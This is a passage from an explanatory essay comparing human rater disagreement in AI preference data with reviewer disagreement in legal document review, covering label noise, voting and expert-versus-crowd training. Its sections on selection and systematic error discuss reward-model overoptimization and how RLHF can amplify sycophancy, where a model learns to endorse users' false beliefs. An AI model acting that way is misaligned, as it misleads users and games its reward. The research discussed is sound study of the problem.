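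Stiennon and colleagues used one hard case to show what labellers disagreed about. In the post being summarised, a bride-to-be described her anxiety over shopping for a dress without her mother and her trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both subjects but attributed to her doubts that she had not quite expressed. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three the second. The written instructions gave more weight to the essence of a post than to accuracy, but included no firm rule for trading one against the other.

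In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) widened the task from summaries to almost anything customers asked of OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each request. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45 if random choices would match half the time. The team picked these contractors partly for their agreement with researchers on a test task. A second group, who took no screening test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (a kappa of about 0.55). The two groups may have judged different outputs, so screening may not explain the gap.

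Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) has a lower figure, with crowd workers agreeing with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, a kappa of roughly 0.26. The workers, mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers called this agreement poor, but they had largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant and had selected them for the quality of their conversations. The researchers also had not expected the workers to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

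### Physicians and other professionals

More recent projects have hired people with relevant qualifications. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests how AI models answer health questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 grades that 186 physicians gave to the models' answers. Each grade records whether an answer met one written criterion on a matter such as emergency referrals or asking for missing information. Nearly every case had exactly two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

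The physicians agreed more often than Stiennon's labellers (77.5% against 72%), but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower, at about 0.36. The physicians marked 77% of their grades as "met", and two people who did that at random would agree 65% of the time.

Another OpenAI test from 2025, GDPval, covers work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports how professionals in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by humans and AI models. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The agreement measure gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict, half when only one of them calls a tie, and none when they prefer different pieces. Agreement between the professionals was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable for scores of this kind, but a rough conversion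 is possible. Two graders who answered at random in the same proportions would score at least 50%, so the equivalent kappa is at most 0.42. The professionals agreed about as much as contractors did on Reddit summaries, though the work they compared was far more complicated.

Two studies show how much agreement depends on graders sharing a standard. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders each wrote their own rubric for a business question and scored the answer against it. Only 46.7% of pairs of scores fell within ten percentage points of each other. In *MKA* (2026), three raters graded professional tasks by AI agents against shared rubrics that specified computed values, tolerances and required fields. They gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time (a kappa of 0.996), as expected when the criteria leave no room for judgement.

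Agreement can vary almost as much between questions about the same outputs. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies from AI models. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how far it reframed the problem, and 0.40 for how far it endorsed what the user had said. The last figure is very uncertain because there were so few replies; its confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

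### Agreement after filtering

The highest published agreement figures for open-ended preferences need careful reading. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of AI answers that the chipmaker NVIDIA released for training reward models. More than 6,400 people rated them. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of computer code needed experience as software engineers. All raters chose from six options ranging from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Their weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements much more than small ones, was 0.89.

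Wang and colleagues calculated agreement between raters after removing many of the disagreements. Three to five people rated each pair. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three were still more than two points apart.

If five raters each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three must get the same answer. Keeping the three that agree best would then give a kappa of 1, even though the labels contain no information. This selection must raise agreement less in HelpSteer3, because its scale has six points and many pairs had fewer than five raters, but 0.89 still does not measure how often two specialists agree.

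*HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that kappa for helpfulness scores rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a similar clean-up. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) put the discarded HelpSteer2 ratings back and turned each rater's scores for two answers into a preference between them. The weighted kappa for these preferences was 0.389.

Holding back one rater's judgment does not show how often raters agree overall if the data are already filtered. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested whether strong preferences from some HelpSteer3 raters predicted the choice of another rater whose judgment was withheld. The match was 100% for preferences of medium and high strength, but the paper says this does not imply universal agreement in the dataset.

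### Raters and document reviewers compared

The table leaves out the filtered and weighted figures, which are not comparable with the rest. The kappas for Stiennon's labellers, InstructGPT (the model Ouyang and colleagues trained) and Anthropic are based on the assumption that raters would agree 50% of the time by chance.

| Who | What they judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers and researchers | Pairs of chat replies | 63% | 0.26 |
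| HealthBench physicians | Answers against one criterion | 77.5% | 0.36 |
| GDPval professionals | Pairs of work products | 70.8% | at most 0.42 |
| Stiennon's labellers | Pairs of summaries | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT training contractors | Ranked answers | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| MKA raters | Work against exact criteria | 99.8% | 0.996 |
| *Verizon review teams A and B* | *Responsiveness* | *70.3%* | *0.24* |
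| *NIST assessors* | *Relevance of news articles* | | *0.45 to 0.51* |

Most raters of open-ended AI outputs have kappas between those of the Verizon teams and the NIST assessors. Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as how careful the raters are, so this comparison doesn't show that they are more careful than Verizon's reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each make independent mistakes on 10% of documents. If half the documents are responsive, the reviewers will agree 82% of the time and have a kappa of 0.64. If only 10% are responsive, they will still agree 82% of the time, but their kappa will be 0.39.

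Other differences raise the raters' agreement relative to the lawyers'. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons on which someone was indifferent, whereas a lawyer has to label every document. Some differences lower it, since a developer may deliberately have raters compare two answers from the same model, which can be almost equally good. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on weaker models, whose work graders could more easily tell from a professional's. The figures are good evidence that neither field can treat a single label as settled, but they depend too much on the choice of items to show which field's labellers are better.

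### Experts and crowds on the same items

Comparing experts with crowd workers requires both to judge the same things. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a dataset, MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field rated each of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Zhang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, but that figure covers all the raters together, so it does not show whether the experts agreed more than the crowd workers did.

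There is clearer evidence that experts notice different things. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), researchers built known flaws into AI answers and had experts and crowd workers compare them. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. Crowd workers' choices gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with several major factual errors a rating of 955, which means the correct answer would win only about 51% of the time. The experts were good at spotting factual errors, though they missed some. Both groups had trouble recognising spelling and grammar mistakes.

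Studies of other kinds of text help explain the difference, although their raters did not judge AI outputs. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German-speaking crowd workers labelled TikTok material for hate speech, and one expert relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. The crowd workers had an average kappa of 0.47 with one another. The expert's kappa averaged 0.65 with individual workers and was 0.73 with their majority vote. One would expect this pattern if the workers mostly shared the expert's standard but each made more mistakes in applying it. In that case, a few more crowd labels can partly replace an expert.

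Some crowds of raters are unreliable. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), a study of errors in dataset labels, reports a kappa of 0.07 for Mechanical Turk workers, barely above the agreement expected by chance.

Expertise helps much less when the item is unclear. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how subject-matter experts, trained non-experts, crowd workers and language models labelled the same texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the language models labelled consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. Agreement among the trained non-experts fell by a similar amount. Experts therefore seem worth their cost mainly where an answer can be factually wrong in a way a layperson would miss, and hiring them is unlikely to produce consensus on matters of interpretation.

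### Taste, unclear requests and mistakes

Grossman and Cormack attributed most disagreement in document review to human error. Zhang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about raters' preferences between AI outputs. They collected pairs of answers from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where every rater had only a slight preference or none. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers drew up a list of causes from 100 of these pairs in each dataset, then three of them independently classified 50 more from each. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

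| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The raters saw one reply of 356 words and another of 53, and choosing either one doesn't look like a mistake. Another user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database software, and both replies were reasonable readings of the request. In one, the model introduced itself as a server, and in the other it imitated the server's command line.

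Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preference, with more than 75% involving factors such as complexity, length or an unclear request. The data support a somewhat weaker claim. The last row of the table counts pairs in which an *answer* contained an error, not pairs in which a rater made a mistake. Some raters may have missed the error, and others may have noticed it but thought it minor. A rater who skimmed both answers and chose the longer one would probably appear under length, as if they had considered the choice carefully. The classifiers also disagreed among themselves, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

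HealthBench offers different evidence because its physicians worked from written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the disagreement rate. Missing or unclear information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medicine itself was uncertain, the rate was only 13.4%.

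These categories still explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the rest was specific to particular combinations of answer, criterion and physician. Some of it may be momentary inconsistency, but this can't be checked because no HealthBench physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated the diagnosis in only 53% of cases. A similar retest of people who rate AI outputs would show how much of their disagreement is a settled difference of opinion. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as something to study rather than simply remove, which makes sense for settled differences.

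### Who decides what a good answer is

Grossman and Cormack could call a reviewer wrong because a Topic Authority had the right to define responsiveness. Nobody has an equally clear right to define good behaviour for a general-purpose AI model. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own project. They trained their model on the preferences of contractors, who followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and judged requests from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

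The developer is the nearest equivalent to a lead lawyer. It is responsible for releasing the model, and it can write a specification, answer raters' questions about it and correct labels that depart from it. A written specification also lets outsiders see what the raters were supposed to reward. Stiennon and colleagues took on this role when they defined a good summary by their own judgment. But they agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so a developer may not have a single view on a question until its staff have discussed it and written down the answer. A company may also want things from its model that its users do not.

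The case for having users judge replies is strongest when a request is unclear, because only the person who typed it, as with the PostgreSQL request, knows which reply they wanted. InstructGPT's contractors had to infer what a customer meant from the prompt, usually without knowing what the output was for. Users are less reliable judges of facts they cannot check, as the broken web links in Anthropic's data suggest, and they may ask for help in harming someone else. "The user" can also mean two parties with different interests. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants a model to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which may not be what those people want.

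The public has a claim to be considered because a model's outputs affect people who never use it. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, and for most of the project OpenAI chose its customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, raters from that group might deserve more weight. They also point out that no model can satisfy everyone, and propose models that different groups could adapt to their own values. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, which learns a community's norms from what its members already accept. Even within one community, three experts agreed only moderately about which responses fitted its norms.

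Much of this conflict goes away if different people have authority over different parts of an answer. On a question about medication, the user can decide how much detail they want, while a pharmacist is a better judge of whether the dose is correct. If a rater approves the wrong dose, a better-informed rater can correct the mistake.

Refusals are harder to divide up. When someone asks for potentially dangerous information, the user may want a full answer, the developer may prefer caution, and people who could be hurt also have an interest in the outcome. A developer can settle the matter for its raters by writing a rule and checking their labels against it. That would make the labels more consistent, but it would not show that the developer had chosen the right rule.

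## When labelling errors cancel out and when they build up

A trained system can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. It learns from thousands of their judgments, and if their mistakes are in different directions, most of them cancel out. If the mistakes are in the same direction, the system learns them too.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed errors cancelling out in chess. They trained models to predict the next move in online games between players below a certain rating. Models trained on players rated up to 1000, or up to 1300, went on to play at about 1500, but only when they almost always played the move they gave the highest probability. Always picking the most common move is in effect taking a majority vote among the players, whereas copying the whole mix of their moves reproduces their average performance. Weak players blunder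 in different ways, so the vote removes many of the blunders.

A model trained on chess players rated up to 1500 did not outplay them. The researchers suspect that these players' moves were too alike. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a careless 2000 player. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) gives uncorrelated errors as the condition for this kind of improvement over the people a model learns from.

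### Random flips

In the simplest model of labelling error, raters who make no slips would prefer answer A to answer B a fraction *p* of the time, but each label has a probability *e* of coming out reversed, whatever the answers are. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use this model for preference labels. The observed rate is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 70% of raters truly prefer A and 20% of labels flip, A wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 62%, of the recorded comparisons. A is still ahead, but its lead in a Bradley-Terry reward model falls from 0.85 to 0.49. The order stays the same for any flip rate *e* below one half. At one half every pair looks like a tie, and above that the order reverses. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found the same compression in real preference datasets, where the reward models' predictions moved towards 50% as the researchers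 flipped more labels.

A reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs, so correct labels on some pairs outweigh a flipped label on another, even when each pair has only one label.

Learning from labels that are sometimes flipped takes more data. If each label has a probability e of being flipped, the distance from 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, here from 20 points to 12. Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, for a simplified class of models, the upper bound on the error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) and falls with the square root of the number of labels. Keeping the same bound therefore takes 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels.

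| Labels flipped | Observed rate when p = 70% | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 62% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 58% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 54% | 25 times |

The bound may be pessimistic at high flip rates. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulated a method that gives less weight to suspicious comparisons. The method's relative error was 0.178 with no flips, 0.285 with 20% flipped and 0.612 with 40% flipped. Dividing 0.178 by 1 − 2e, where e is the flip rate, would give 0.30 at 20% and 0.89 at 40%.

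A developer who knows the flip rate e can also undo the compression by computing the true rate, p = (observed rate − e)/(1 − 2e). Chowdhury and colleagues build this kind of correction into training. The correction restores the size of the lead but not the lost information, so the developer still needs the extra labels.

Real raters probably make more mistakes on close calls than on obvious ones, as *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) assumes in one of its noise tests. These mistakes should do less harm, because it matters little which of two nearly equal answers a rater picks. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, under which labels flip most often on close pairs. Although 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, the results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless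 labels. The paper's theory predicts that more comparisons are needed for the trend to appear when labels are noisy.

### Rare categories

Document reviewers face a harder problem because responsive documents are usually rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are responsive. A reviewer who finds 80% of them and wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,900 as responsive will produce 80 correct positive labels and 99 wrong ones, so only 45% of the positive labels are right.

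If half the documents in a batch were responsive, the same error rates would leave 99% of the positive labels right. Continuous active learning (CAL) has this advantage in its early, richer batches, though it is probably smaller in practice because the unresponsive documents in those batches resemble responsive ones and are easier to mislabel.

A classifier can sometimes still learn from the 179 labels. Responsive documents have an 80% chance of a positive label and other documents only a 1% chance, so with enough examples the classifier can learn the difference. The errors do less harm when the 99 documents wrongly labelled positive cover unrelated subjects, because they then share no vocabulary for the classifier to pick up. If they are all about children's football practice, the classifier will learn to label documents on that subject as responsive.

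Losey (2013), in *Less Is More*, reports similar reasoning from Webber. Documents that a trainer wrongly marks as relevant may do little harm if they use much the same words as the relevant ones. Webber suggested three situations in which errors would do serious harm, though he admitted that these were somewhat speculative:

- The trainers do not know a specialised vocabulary that identifies relevant documents, so it never enters the training data.
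- They have a consistently wrong idea of relevance.
- They reject so many relevant documents that the relevant vocabulary no longer looks like a strong sign of relevance.

Labelling errors harm measurement more than training. A perfect classifier that returned exactly the 100 responsive documents would have 80% precision and only 45% recall when graded against the reviewer's 179 positive labels. Cormack and Grossman argue that a false-positive rate well below 1% is enough to explain why the best teams' estimated recall on four TREC 2009 requests rose from under 20% to about 80% after the labels were corrected.

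Preference labels mostly avoid this problem, but raters who check outputs for a rare safety violation do not.

### Voting and weighting

Collecting several labels for each item also reduces random error. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such raters, the majority is right on 94.2%. If the three raters always make the same mistakes, their majority is still right on only 80% of items, and the two extra labels add cost but no information.

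Raters are independent here if, once the right answer is known, one rater's label doesn't help predict another's, so independent raters can still agree often. Raters are not independent if some items are harder than others, if they learned from the same misleading instructions, or if they discuss their answers. The labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' summary project seem not to have been independent. Taking a majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to only 77%, while independent errors would have given about 81%.

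*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much dependence costs. If γ is the correlation between any two voters' errors, *n* voters are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, nine raters are worth about 3.5, and no number of raters is worth more than five. Machines have the same difficulty. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried only about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding judges beyond five brought almost no benefit.

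Correlation does not always limit how accurate a group can be. In the *Odds Law* analysis, a very large group goes wrong only on items that each member is more likely to get wrong than right. Suppose raters are right 85% of the time on most items but only 35% of the time on the 10% of items that are misleading. Each rater is then right 80% of the time overall. A very large group will approach 90% but not exceed it, because it will get nearly every misleading item wrong, while a single rater would get 35% of them right.

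Combining labels from reviewers who are right somewhat more often than not adds information, provided that they don't all misunderstand the same documents. Losey argues that crowds cannot supply specialist knowledge, because adding zeros together always gives zero. This is true of reviewers who know nothing about the point at issue.

A plain vote also counts a careless rater as much as a careful one. Dawid and Skene proposed an alternative in 1979, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes as a way to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers. It needs no answer key. In outline, it works like this:

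1. Take the majority label on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates against the provisional answers.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the results settle.

In the simplest version, each rater has a single accuracy *a*, and their vote has a weight of ln[a/(1 − a)]. A rater who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, slightly more than the combined weight of seven raters who are each right 60% of the time.

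Weighting helps most when raters differ widely in quality. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Mix and Match*, compared crowd workers' relevance judgments with those of NIST's assessors. Dawid-Skene weighting raised agreement from 65% to 70% in a collection where the workers' reliability varied a lot, but only from 80% to 81% where it varied less. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, accuracy was 81.2% with a majority vote and 88.2% with Dawid-Skene. The gap shrank to about three points when mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones.

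The method can also do worse than a plain vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives the example of workers who are expert in only one type of item. Dawid-Skene weighting also gives them extra influence on the other type, where they lack expertise. The method also assumes that raters make errors independently. If most raters share a mistake, the calculation counts their agreement as evidence of reliability and reduces the weight of the rater who got it right.

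### Systematic error and tests that share it

Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it leaves systematic error in place and only makes the biased estimate more precise. Suppose that 60% of the time, raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to an equally well-written correction. The reward model that best fits these choices scores the endorsement higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, and a million more labels from similar raters would not remove that gap.

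Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this case assuming unlimited data. They found that the average log-odds across pairs matters, not how often raters lean towards agreement. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time on nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time on the rest, perhaps because agreeing there would be absurd. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the few emphatic judgments outweigh the many mild ones and the reward slightly favours correction overall. Other biases could enter in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers labels that shift with the rater's own state.

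Tests also become unreliable if their labels contain the same error. Suppose a trainer consistently and wrongly rejects the 30 spreadsheets among 100 responsive documents. A classifier that learns this habit returns only the other 70, while a better one returns all 100. A test that uses the trainer's labels would count the 30 spreadsheets as mistakes by the better classifier.

| Classifier | Recall / precision against the trainer's labels | True recall / precision |
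|---|---|---|
| Returns 70, omits the spreadsheets | 100% / 100% | 70% / 100% |
| Returns all 100 | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% |

When classifiers are tested against the trainer's own labels, one that repeats all the trainer's errors scores higher than one that makes no errors. Cormack and Grossman point out that no system can reproduce random flaws in the test labels, but a system can reproduce systematic flaws if it has similar ones. They therefore want the labels used for testing to be conditionally independent of those used for training, which is the same condition that voting requires.

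In a lawsuit, a subject-matter expert (SME) can often stop a trainer's consistent errors from building up. Webber thought that a trainer's consistently wrong idea of relevance was presumably the easiest problem to catch if an SME was available to check the work. The check fails if the wrong idea is the SME's own.

### What selection does

Even harmless-looking random error becomes a problem when someone uses a score to pick a winner, because the winner has usually been lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the mathematics for a score that equals true quality plus independent error. If both are normally distributed around zero, then

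expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, the expected quality is half the score. Suppose a model writes 100 answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will average about 3.5, but the answer that earned it will have an average quality of only about 1.8. Picking by true quality would have given 2.5. Selection has still helped, since a random answer averages zero, but by half as much as the score suggests. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) puts the general point, an estimate that is unbiased across all the options is no longer unbiased for the one that looks best.

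Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell as they optimised harder, so these assumptions can't fully explain their result. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, and finds cases where the goal stops improving or gets worse as the score rises.

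A document classifier has a milder version of this problem. It will rank some documents too highly, but it works from a fixed collection and cannot write new documents that exploit its mistakes. In CAL, the reviewer's corrections also go straight back into training. A language model trained to maximise a reward keeps writing new answers, and each update favours those with high scores, including answers that were scored too highly. Gao and colleagues calculate that regularly collecting labels on the model's latest outputs should reduce the damage from unfamiliar outputs, but not the loss from ordinary random error.

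Training that favours high-scoring answers can turn a slight systematic bias among raters into a much stronger one in the model. In Shapira and colleagues' idealised version of training, the final model multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is again the drift penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If raters favour agreement 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, and the answers otherwise score the same, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power 1/β. A model that originally endorsed the false belief 20% of the time would then do so 36% of the time with β at 0.5, about 65% at 0.2 and about 94% at 0.1.

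Real training only approximates this formula, and a reward for accuracy could outweigh the bias. But Shapira and colleagues also used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting answers, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

### Predictions for the experiments

If first-level reviewers' labels differ from an SME's mainly because of random mistakes, a classifier trained on their labels should rank documents nearly as well as one trained on the SME's. It should do much worse on any type of document that the reviewers consistently misunderstand. Having an SME correct the labels on those documents should improve the classifier more than having the SME correct the same number of random mistakes.

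Randomly flipping a moderate share of preference labels should do little harm to AI training, and more data should undo most of it. Flipping the same number of labels in a consistent direction should do more harm, and more data of the same kind would not undo it. Training harder against the reward model should make that harm worse, while tests that use labels from the same raters continue to show improvement.

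## Experiments that change who trains the document classifier

In 2013, lawyers and software developers argued about whether a subject-matter expert (SME) had to label the training documents. Contract reviewers cost far less, and if most of their mistakes cancel out, a client gains little by paying an expert instead. Researchers have tested this by training classifiers on one person's labels and scoring the results against someone else's.

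### One expert or a team of reviewers

Losey, the lawyer who had compared his own labels from two searches, argued for a single SME. Citing the programmers' maxim "garbage in, garbage out", he argued that early training steers everything that follows, so a team that trains the software inconsistently may never find the right documents. He also thought that contract reviewers lacked the necessary knowledge. The best evidence is often unexpected, and Losey wrote that he could read a crucial document in an immigration case and think it irrelevant because he does not know immigration law. He conceded that a team might manage without an SME in a simple matter, such as a divorce case about intimate messages.

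Tredennick, chief executive of the review software company Catalyst, said that almost everyone involved in technology-assisted review (TAR) held this view. He described a panel where one speaker was sure that four or five experts could not train a classifier together but wondered whether two or three might. Tredennick questioned whether the training needed an expert at all.

Catalyst's chief scientist, Jeremy Pickens, joined the argument in the comments on Losey's post. He thought the answer depended on which mistakes reviewers tend to make. If they mostly mark unresponsive documents as responsive, software can compensate for much of the damage. A manager of review teams replied that this was the more common mistake on his projects, partly because he told reviewers to mark a document responsive when in any doubt. Pickens believed a well-designed process around the training would improve the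 outcome, whether SMEs, other reviewers or both did the labelling.

Losey reports that in Catalyst's preliminary tests, classifiers trained on deliberately wrong labels still did better than manual review. For these tests, Pickens used documents from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) whose labels a Topic Authority had overturned. Losey answered on his blog, e-Discovery Team, that these documents were close calls, and that such errors may do little harm early in training but matter later. His claim that they were close calls is hard to reconcile with Grossman and Cormack's finding, which he accepts, that the Topic Authority was clearly right about nearly 90% of the overturned labels they sampled.

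Roitblat, the first author of the Verizon study, expected that having more people label documents would make the labels less consistent and the classifier worse. One comment on Losey's post gives an extreme example, in which ten training documents contain the word "fraud" and reviewers mark five of them responsive. The comment concludes that the word gives the classifier no information, which is true only if reviewers also mark about half of the other documents responsive. If they mark only 1% of the others responsive, "fraud" is a very strong clue despite the inconsistent labels.

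### Training on a colleague's labels

In *Assessor disagreement and text classifier accuracy*, William Webber and Pickens (2013) measured how changing the trainer affects a classifier's accuracy. They used the news articles from Voorhees's study, which the person who wrote each search topic and two other assessors had all judged. They trained some classifiers on the topic writer's labels and others on another assessor's, then scored them all against the topic writer's labels.

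When another assessor trained the classifier, a reviewer would have to read 25% further down the ranking, on average, to find the same number of relevant documents. A team that would have read 20,000 documents with a classifier trained by an expert would have to read 25,000. Changing the trainer worsened results more when the classifier had to label each document as relevant or not, rather than rank the documents.

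A likely reason is that some people apply stricter standards than others. Suppose three relevant documents score 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 after training by the topic's author, but 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 after training by a stricter assessor. If both classifiers score all the other documents lower than these three, their rankings are equally good. But with a cut-off at 0.50, the first classifier returns all three documents and the second returns none. A legal team can correct this by moving the cut-off if it has a control set labelled to the right standard.

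Webber acknowledged in a comment on Losey's blog that the collection was not very representative of legal discovery. The trainers weren't typical either. Cormack and Grossman note that most of the assessors were former analysts at the US National Security Agency. The 25% is therefore the effect of replacing one skilled searcher with another who has a different idea of the topic. A contract lawyer who does not understand the case might do worse.

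*Impact of Surrogate Assessments on High-Recall Retrieval* (Roegiest, Cormack and colleagues, 2015) re-analysed data from earlier studies and found a larger effect. It studied classifiers that learn from one fixed batch of labels, as in TAR 1.0. When a single stand-in replaced the authoritative assessor as trainer, people often had to read much further down the ranking to reach the same recall.

The researchers then swapped the roles of the authority and the stand-in. The ranking was still worse when the classifier was trained by the person who was not the authority. If the original authority had been better at recognising relevant documents, the swap should have removed the disadvantage. The harm seems to have come from the trainer and the scorer having different ideas of relevance. Roegiest's doctoral thesis, *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*,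 also attributes the gap to differences of opinion rather than lesser ability.

Two changes closed much of the gap, and sometimes all of it: training on labels from several stand-ins, and having the stand-in mark borderline documents as relevant. Both broaden what the classifier treats as relevant, making it more likely to include whatever the authority has in mind. The benefit of generous labelling supports Pickens's view that over-marking is the safer mistake. The benefit of using several people counts against Losey's advice to use as few trainers as possible, at least when none of them is the SME. These results do not show that several SMEs would train a classifier better than one.

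### Deliberate mistakes and soft labels

Scholtes, Mary Mack and Tim van Cann put known errors into the training labels and found that the labels could contain a very large margin of error before the results became unacceptable. *The Impact of Incorrect Training Sets and Rolling Collections on Technology-Assisted Review* (Scholtes, 2013) summarises their experiments.

This finding is reassuring about carelessness, but it says less about misunderstandings that lead a reviewer to mislabel every document of a certain type.

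In *Soft Labeling for Multi-Pass Document Review*, Cheng, Jones and colleagues (2013) studied reviews in which documents receive more than one label. A soft label expresses how likely a document is to be responsive, rather than a plain yes or no. For example, if two of three reviewers mark an email responsive, its training label could be 0.67. The classifier then learns less from disputed documents than from unanimous ones, and the minority's opinion still counts. In *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery*, Vinjumur (2015) cites this work as evidence that noisy labels can improve a classifier when several people label the documents.

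Cormack told Losey that the effect of training errors in the studies by Scholtes, Cheng and Pickens was, in short, "not much". Losey was not persuaded. In his later *TAR Course*, he accepts that algorithms can correct some inconsistent labels, "but not that many".

### Expert and non-expert labels on privilege

Vinjumur's own experiment was about legal privilege. Privilege should be a good test of expertise because it depends on legal rules as well as on a document's subject. For example, an email between a lawyer and a client may lose its protection if the wrong third person receives a copy.

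The labels came from a 2010 TREC exercise on Enron's emails, in which assessors judged 6,766 document "families", each consisting of an email and its attachments. A senior litigator acted as Topic Authority and ruled on 536 of them:

- 237 that a participating team had appealed
- 76 on which two assessors had disagreed
- 223 drawn at random

Vinjumur set aside 252 of these families as a test set, resampling so that disputed families were not over-represented, and used the litigator's rulings as the correct answers. The classifiers trained on sets of 279 families, about 60% of them privileged:

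| Training families | Who labelled them |
|---|---|
| Mostly disputed | The litigator |
| The same families | The assessors |
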